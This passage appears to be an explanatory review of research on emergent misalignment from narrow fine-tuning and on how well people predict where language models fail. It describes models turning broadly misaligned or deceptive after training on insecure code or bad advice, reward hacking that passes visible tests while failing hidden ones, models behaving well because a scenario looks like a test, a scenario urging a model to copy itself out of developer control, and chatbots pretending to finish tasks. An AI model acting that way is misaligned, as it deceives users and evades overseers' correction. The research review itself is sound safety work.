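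Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had learned the villain persona from ordinary text before they were fine-tuned.

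### Two rival accounts

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning undoes the controls OpenAI added and returns the model to something closer to the raw text predictor. Two results count against this explanation. Training on secure code should also weaken the controls to some extent, but it caused no misalignment. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This version had far fewer controls to lose, yet it wasn't broadly misaligned until they trained it on bad advice, when it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

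Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make a stronger case against the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they averaged a model's internal activity over the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average, and compared this distance with how evil the answers were after fine-tuning. Closer prompts got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning there was almost no such relationship (−0.07). The −0.73 slightly overstates the relationship because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer of each network, although many other layers gave a similar pattern.

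Format had a large effect too. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code with the same content, the model became much less misaligned. On average, such changes of format cut misalignment by about half. Models that were instructed to be evil were more evil on average than the fine-tuned models, but how evil they were showed no consistent relationship with distance. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not the adoption of a general evil persona.

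Li and colleagues' results rule out a complete switch of character, which the original 20% rate had already made doubtful, but not a persona that fine-tuning strengthens most on prompts like those in its training data. They can predict where the misalignment will be strongest, but a prompt's distance from the training data doesn't by itself explain why training on bad code leads to praise for dictators rather than, say, bad spelling.

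Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, combine the two ideas. They fine-tuned each model to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under a single opening instruction. They tried 15 instructions, from "You are a helpful assistant" to more unusual roles. A habit's narrowness is its rate under the training instruction minus its average rate under the others. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies under the training instruction and in an average of 20% under the others, the narrowness is 70 percentage points.

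Habits spread more widely when the role used in training was closer to the model's default persona, as measured by the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Narrowness is the degree to which a habit stayed confined to the training role. Its average correlation with the role's distance from the default persona was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another. To test whether closeness was a cause, the researchers first trained a model to reply under a "playful" instruction as it did by default. When they then taught it flattery under that instruction, narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. Closeness to the default persona may help explain why some bad habits spread to every conversation and others don't.

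### How common it is, and how to undo it

Most early studies used a few questions and reported a single rate. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, after fine-tuning each model on each of 13 datasets. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. To compare behaviours that were already common with rare ones, they calculated

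Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 75% afterwards, Δ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The table shows averages over the datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
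| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect. But the effect varied widely between models and had no clear relationship with their size, although the first experiments had suggested that larger models were more vulnerable. Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its high score.

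The results also depended on which questions were asked. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original study's eight questions but increased discrimination. Few or no misaligned answers to those questions are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has done no harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

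Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* initially found an equally quick recovery, but it largely disappeared once the researchers removed a difference in length between the replies in the good and bad examples. The study doesn't show that length also explains the OpenAI result, but anyone testing a remedy should check for this effect.

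Preventing unintended changes during training may work better than repairing them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages a model from changing its behaviour under a chosen reference persona while it learns something else. They tested it on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by a trick, such as writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. The penalty cut reward hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tried, and the model still became more accurate. However, developers need to know in advance which persona to preserve.

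### Training on the decisions that matter

Developers train models largely on conversations and fairly small tasks, but may later rely on them for much more important decisions. Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposes training on important decisions directly. He compares the problem to recognising forks. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between them. A fork with six lies just outside that range, and even people may wonder whether it is a fork. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far from all the training pictures. Herd thinks the change from chatbot to running the world is of this last kind.

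He suggests generating many scenarios around a few crucial decisions. In one, a user argues persuasively that the model should help to copy itself out of its developer's control. In another, there is a strong argument that the model's real goal differs from the one its developer stated. The scenarios should also vary in ways that ought not to matter, such as length and setting. The CoinRun results are encouraging, since changing 2% of the levels made such a difference. But Langosco and colleagues knew exactly what to vary, because they had created the problem themselves.

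Herd also points out that a network always generalises correctly by its own internal standards, so it generalises badly only relative to people's hopes. The player that ran past the coin perfectly followed the rule it had learned. More varied training examples can help because they rule out standards people didn't intend.

One commenter replied to Herd's proposal that Anthropic had tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired. Unusual, high-stakes scenarios tend to look like tests, and a model that behaves well only because a situation looks like a test has learned another shortcut. Herd suggested that more examples in more varied settings might help, but he wasn't sure how much.

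Another commenter asked what the relevant dimensions were. Tines are easy to count, but nobody has a list of the ways one moral decision can differ from another. There may be so many that covering even slightly more of them would require vastly more data. Herd replied that nobody really knows. For example, he said, training might reinforce honesty in general or only when somebody can check.

Herd himself raises a further problem. If most of a model's training rewards it for pursuing power, a few examples in which it concludes that it is only a helpful assistant would misrepresent its goals. A model that reasons well might eventually reject those examples.

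### Do values need a different method?

Some researchers doubt that more examples can ever be a reliable way to teach values, because values, unlike factual beliefs, have no external test. People can correct a wrong belief about bridges by looking at bridges, and an AI system can drop the concept of money if it predicts the world better without it. But a system that dropped the concept of a human being for the same reason could no longer give humans any special weight. On this view, AI systems need an explicit mechanism for extending values to new situations. It would have to detect when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters, identify the features relevant to the decision, and weigh them.

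Its supporters regard picking out the features as the hardest part. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Anyone who saw the chicken would have known that it wasn't a man. But a language model told only that it is "a small, pale and rather stupid fellow" may well conclude that it is human. The model can reason correctly from that description and still be wrong, because the description is misleading.

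Critics reply that the comparison is unfair. A person who sees the chicken receives far more information than a model that reads a dozen words about it, so the model's mistake may reflect poor data rather than a missing ability. They also point out that better data and training have repeatedly closed gaps that looked fundamental. For example, image models learned to recognise sketches once their training data included them, and the best models mastered the ARC games within a year.

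Supporters of an explicit mechanism accept that developers can usually fix a weakness once it becomes a benchmark, but they argue that after each fix the system still fails in other unfamiliar situations. Their main example is driverless cars, though it is weaker now that Waymo runs taxis without drivers. Both sides can read this history as support. If the remaining failures become rarer and milder, more data may be enough in practice, but one failure in a very important decision could outweigh thousands of successes.

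Critics also ask how anyone could verify that such a mechanism extends values correctly if there is no external test. A reasonable answer is that researchers could show that it does so at least as well as people would. But comparison with human judgement is itself an external test, and researchers could also apply it to a model trained on more varied examples. The argument from the nature of values therefore doesn't favour an explicit mechanism as strongly as it first seems to.

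Emergent misalignment also suggests that current models readily extend something like values to new situations, even from a few thousand examples of code. In the teaching control, they responded to the difference between harming a user and helping one, which most people would consider the relevant difference. But developers lack reliable control over what a model infers from its examples. Better data can improve that control when people know which answer they want. If they disagree or have never considered the question, somebody has to settle the answer before any method can teach it or test for it.

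## Studies of what people expect a model to do

Users rarely know which answers a model's developers decided it should give. They form their own expectations by trying the model on a few questions and predicting from the results what else it can do. These predictions can be wrong even if the model does exactly what its developers intended.

### From one answer to the next question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people predict a model's performance from an answer they have seen. The function takes one question and the model's answer to it, and gives the probability a person then assigns to the model getting some other question right. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic, but will probably infer nothing about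 its knowledge of Japanese literature.

The researchers used an online survey to measure how seeing one of a language model's answers changes what people expect of it on other questions. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey never named a model, so opinions about particular products had little influence.

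When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. They therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly used those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT distinguished pairs that changed people's estimates from pairs that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the model's answer was right. Wrong answers also affected people's estimates more than right ones. BERT's predicted probability of a revision averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour changes what people expect of the model in chemistry, while a right answer hardly does.

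A student who can't do the easy questions usually can't do the hard ones either, and experiments suggest that people reason about machines in the same way. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which an error on an "easy" task lowered people's estimates of a model's accuracy more than an error on a hard one.

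### A better model that does worse

An ordinary benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, Σ p(x) t(x), where p(x) is question x's share of the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. If people choose what to ask, the shares depend on the model, and accuracy in use is Σ h(x | f) t(x), where h(x | f) is how often people give question x to model f. A model can score badly on this measure because it can answer few questions correctly, or because people tend to ask it the ones it gets wrong.

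Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable calculus. Users of the first model soon notice its limits and give it only arithmetic. Users of the second see it solve an advanced problem, conclude that it is good at mathematics, and use it for all three subjects. If they use it equally on each, a third of their use is on the subject it cannot do.

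| | Knows only arithmetic | Also knows multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed test, one third from each subject | 33% | 67% |
| Accuracy on the questions users choose | 100% | 67% |

The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it is less accurate in use. Out of 300 questions, 100 in each subject, the first model answers 100 correctly and leaves 200 to people, while the second answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. The second model is still the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, which is probably not true for drug doses.

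To find out whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them on 500 pairs of questions, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. A model scores higher when people are expected to be confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. The weight on wrong answers depends on how sure a user wants to be before relying on the model. Four of the models scored as follows.

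| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who need to be 50% sure and the worst for those who need to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

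The difference in the last column is very small. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the answers a model got wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them, with GPT-4 only a point or two above Alpaca. The question pairs were also random, so seeing the first answer usually didn't help people predict the second. The study is better evidence that people can't tell from one answer where a model will fail than that this is harder with larger models.

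### Errors on easy questions

If models failed only on questions that people find hard, users could rely on them for the easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a safe range in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
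- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering science questions, from school to graduate level
- transforming information, such as shortening each keynote in a conference agenda by 15 minutes

To compare difficulty across different kinds of task, researchers asked people how likely humans were to fail at them. For each kind of task, they then chose a measurable feature that matched these expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it to an expected failure rate. The rate was 18% for the anagram "efe" (fee) and 50% for "ngiotuq" (quoting).

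Models got more answers wrong as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide on average. But models still made errors at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

Early models often failed by producing something that wasn't an answer at all, which any user would notice. Models trained to follow instructions gave more right answers but also more plausible wrong ones, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. In a second survey, people who judged whether the models' outputs were correct often accepted wrong ones. Such mistakes were rare only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

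Zhou and colleagues call a model "less reliable" when its errors are harder for users to predict, whether or not it makes more of them. They point out that early models failed at sums like 20 + 183 so predictably that nobody used them for addition.

### What current models find hard

These two studies are dated because they tested models from 2023 and earlier. Zhou and colleagues also note that they left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning methods. The sums that the tested models got wrong are no longer good examples of what a leading model gets wrong.

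Models still make errors on easy questions, however. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions meant to be trivial for people but to contain a trap. All eight models answered ten of the questions correctly every time, and none ever answered three of the others correctly. The researchers didn't test people on the same questions, so "trivial" is the designers' opinion, and people fall for trick questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), released in November, notes that models with gold-medal results in programming contests can still fail at tasks people consider simple. It separates two possible causes, a missing ability and an ability that the model uses inconsistently. Asking again may help users only in the second case.

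Puzzles that thousands of people have already attempted allow a more exact comparison. In the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee, players make words from seven given letters and must use one particular letter in every word. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave 58 of these puzzles to models from three families and compared the words each model missed with the results of 10,000 players per puzzle. The rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means the words have the same order of difficulty for the model and the players, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

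Some of the mismatches would surprise players. About 91% of people found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. Weak models don't fully explain this. Tuck and Verma ran 39 combinations of model and settings, 30 of them with the open Qwen models. Even if those 30 always missed the word, the other nine, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, must have missed it more than two-thirds of the time. The models also tended to miss "papa", "nana" and "illicit". Tuck and Verma suggest that models rely too much on common letter patterns, but they didn't test this. The players could also use hints, such as a list of the first two letters of the remaining words, so the words may be harder than the human scores suggest.

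The match was closer in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation for something. The number of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the number of people who did. Averaging over many models removes some noise, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the Spelling Bee results. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 and other models on Dutch word puzzles, found that familiar answers were easier for both people and models, but most other features of a puzzle had little to do with whether people or models solved it.

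When the same problems are difficult for both people and models, users can predict the models' errors more easily but have more trouble correcting them. On the explanation problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right only 48.7% of the time, compared with 78.8% overall. A person checking the models' answers would therefore be least able to correct them on the problems the models most often get wrong. When a network misclassifies different photographs than people do, its mistakes are harder to predict, but a person may catch more of them.

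### What models think students find hard

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured which questions 21 models got wrong and, separately, which questions the models predicted people would get wrong. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test, all with difficulty ratings from real test-takers.

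To measure prediction, they showed a model each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. To measure the models' own difficulty, they had all 21 models take the exams without the answers and rated each question by how the group did on it. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with how difficult the questions were for students.

| Exam | GPT-4.1's predictions | GPT-5's predictions | What the models found hard |
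|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| English reading | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

On average GPT-5 scored 0.34 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, although GPT-5 was better at answering the questions. The models' predictions agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the more advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were.

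Li and colleagues say that how hard the models find the questions matches how hard students find them even less well than the models' predictions do. This is true if the comparison is with a good predictor like GPT-4.1, but the average predictions of all 21 models correlate at 0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41 on the four exams, almost the same as the figures in the last column.

The figures in that column are low partly because few questions were hard for the models. About 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students were easy for at least nine in ten models. Questions that most models failed made up at most 1.3% of the easiest third for students on any exam. These results are more encouraging than those of Zhou and colleagues, though a single model can still fail an easy question that most others get right, and exam questions are a familiar format.

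Asking a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's predictions over several imagined kinds of student helped more, and raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think the averaging only reduces noise and doesn't show that the model can imitate students.

The researchers also report that models can barely identify their own limits, because the difficulty they predicted was a poor guide to which questions they would get wrong, only slightly better than guessing for most models. But the researchers had asked how hard the questions were for students. A model that could predict its own errors perfectly could still rate a question as hard for students and answer it easily, so the result is weak evidence about how well models can predict their own errors.

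### Long gaps between the pylons

Average accuracy can mislead a user even if it is measured correctly. Gans (2026) explains why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and the planks between them sag more the longer the gap. Suppose gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the way on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they consider anything over 6 metres unsafe, they would decide to cross based on the 5-metre average, but not based on the 6.8-metre one.

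Doubling the number of pylons cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The average experienced gap falls to 3.4 metres, so the bridge is acceptable, but the long gaps still make up 80% of the crossing. According to Gans, this helps explain why model failures keep surprising people even as benchmark scores rise.

In the full model, pylons stand at random points along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length, and the correct answer varies randomly between them. The model estimates answers by drawing a straight line from one pylon to the next. In a gap of length X, at distance d from one end, its expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at the pylons, largest in the middle, and X/6 on average. The average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap containing a random task is 2/λ long on average, because longer gaps cover more of the line. The expected squared error for a random task is therefore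 (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ), twice the average for a gap of length 1/λ.

A user who can't see the gaps should rely on the model only if they can tolerate an average error of 1/(3λ). With one pylon every 5 metres on average, that error is 1.67, but calculating it from the average gap gives 0.83. A user who can tolerate an average error of 1.2 would wrongly rely on the model if they used the lower figure.

The result changes if users can see where the pylons are, because they can use the model for tasks near a pylon and do the others another way. Gans shows that such a user always gains something from the model, even if using it blindly would be a mistake. His formula gives a gain of about 0.34 for someone at the threshold, on a scale where a perfect model is worth 1 and blind use is worth 0.

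This is a theory, and its conclusions depend on its assumptions. Real gaps aren't random, since developers work on the failures that users complain about. If that made every gap 5 metres long, the average gap users experience would also be 5 metres. Gans treats evening out the gaps as a separate improvement from adding more pylons. Users also don't choose tasks at random. Those who stick to what has worked before will meet fewer long gaps than he assumes, but those who expect a model to handle single-variable calculus because it can do multivariable calculus may meet one.

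### Should models meet people's expectations?

The best argument for using human expectation as a standard is that people who delegate tasks to a model can't check every result, so they have to decide in advance which ones to check. If errors occur where people expect them, people can check those answers and accept the rest. The surveys by Zhou and colleagues suggest that even checking everything wouldn't be enough, because people miss many wrong answers when they check.

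Ilievski and colleagues add that people and machines can work together well without reasoning alike, as long as their results match. A doctor doesn't need to know how a program recognises a tumour if the two agree on what it is. But if they diagnose different types of tumour, comparing results can't settle which diagnosis is right, and they need to compare reasons in terms that both can use. Matching results may therefore be enough for routine cases, but oversight is most needed when results differ.

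People are often wrong, which is a serious objection to judging models by human expectations. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example of human overgeneralisation. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models made similar mistakes when a one-word change to a problem about cause and effect changed the right answer. A model that met people's expectations by making the same mistakes would not help people find those mistakes.

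People also disagree, and may not know what they want until they see an answer. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies expectation in another sense, as what users hope to get from a reply, and infers it from their follow-up messages in 12,000 real conversations. The best of six models, GPT-4o, scored 2.72 out of 5. These are older models, and the benchmark was built from conversations where users asked for something more, so it will contain many replies that fell short. The study still shows how little of what people want is in their first message, perhaps partly because some wishes form only after they read the reply.

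Many people want a system that can do what they can't. Those who expected a model to fail on the hardest medical questions were wrong, but they have little reason to be unhappy that it succeeded.

These objections mostly apply to using people's answers as the standard for a model's answers. They are much weaker against the demand that people should be able to predict where a model will fail. A chess program that beats everyone makes moves nobody expects, but its users know that it will play well and don't use it for other tasks. A model can therefore perform far above human level and still be predictable in this sense. Users can also learn to predict a model better, so a mismatch between their expectations and its behaviour isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

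### Change the model, inform the user, or both

To make models' errors easier to anticipate, Zhou and colleagues propose training that penalises errors on questions people find easy and errors people fail to notice, and that teaches models when to decline. This would need large collections of human judgements. A model could also learn to match people's sense of difficulty by getting worse at hard questions. Declining is better than answering wrongly, but a model that declined everything people find hard would be much less useful.

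The other remedy is to inform users, but the obvious way, showing them the model's own explanations, doesn't seem to work well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each condition, the rise in accuracy could easily be chance. Giving explanations is worse than giving no help if the added confidence leads people to check less.

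A model's written reasoning may mislead people. When people reason badly, it often shows, and some even say they are no good at that type of problem. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) suggests that a model's text may stay coherent when its reasoning fails, so readers miss these warning signs.

Telling users plainly what a model can't do is more promising. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) looked at how chatbots responded to requests they couldn't fulfil. Some refused, qualified their answers or steered the user to a different task. Others pretended to have done what the user asked, or tried without mentioning any limitation. A refusal can show users where the model's abilities end, but pretending to have done the task misleads them.

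In Gans's theory, the value of telling users where a model works depends on how good the model already is. If it is too unreliable to use blindly, a moderate improvement may change nothing, because cautious users still won't adopt it. Showing them where it works makes it useful at once. Once the model is good enough to use blindly, this information adds less as the model improves. A hospital tolerates far less error than someone planning a holiday, so the same model can be good enough to use blindly for the holiday but not in the hospital.

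Training the better of the two calculus models in single-variable calculus would give 300 right answers out of 300. A warning that it can't do single-variable calculus would give 200 out of 200, leaving the other 100 questions to people, and would take almost no work. Training is the better remedy if it works, and the warning is useful until then. But the developers can do neither until somebody discovers the problem, and people who assume that a model that can do advanced mathematics can also do the basics are unlikely to test for it.
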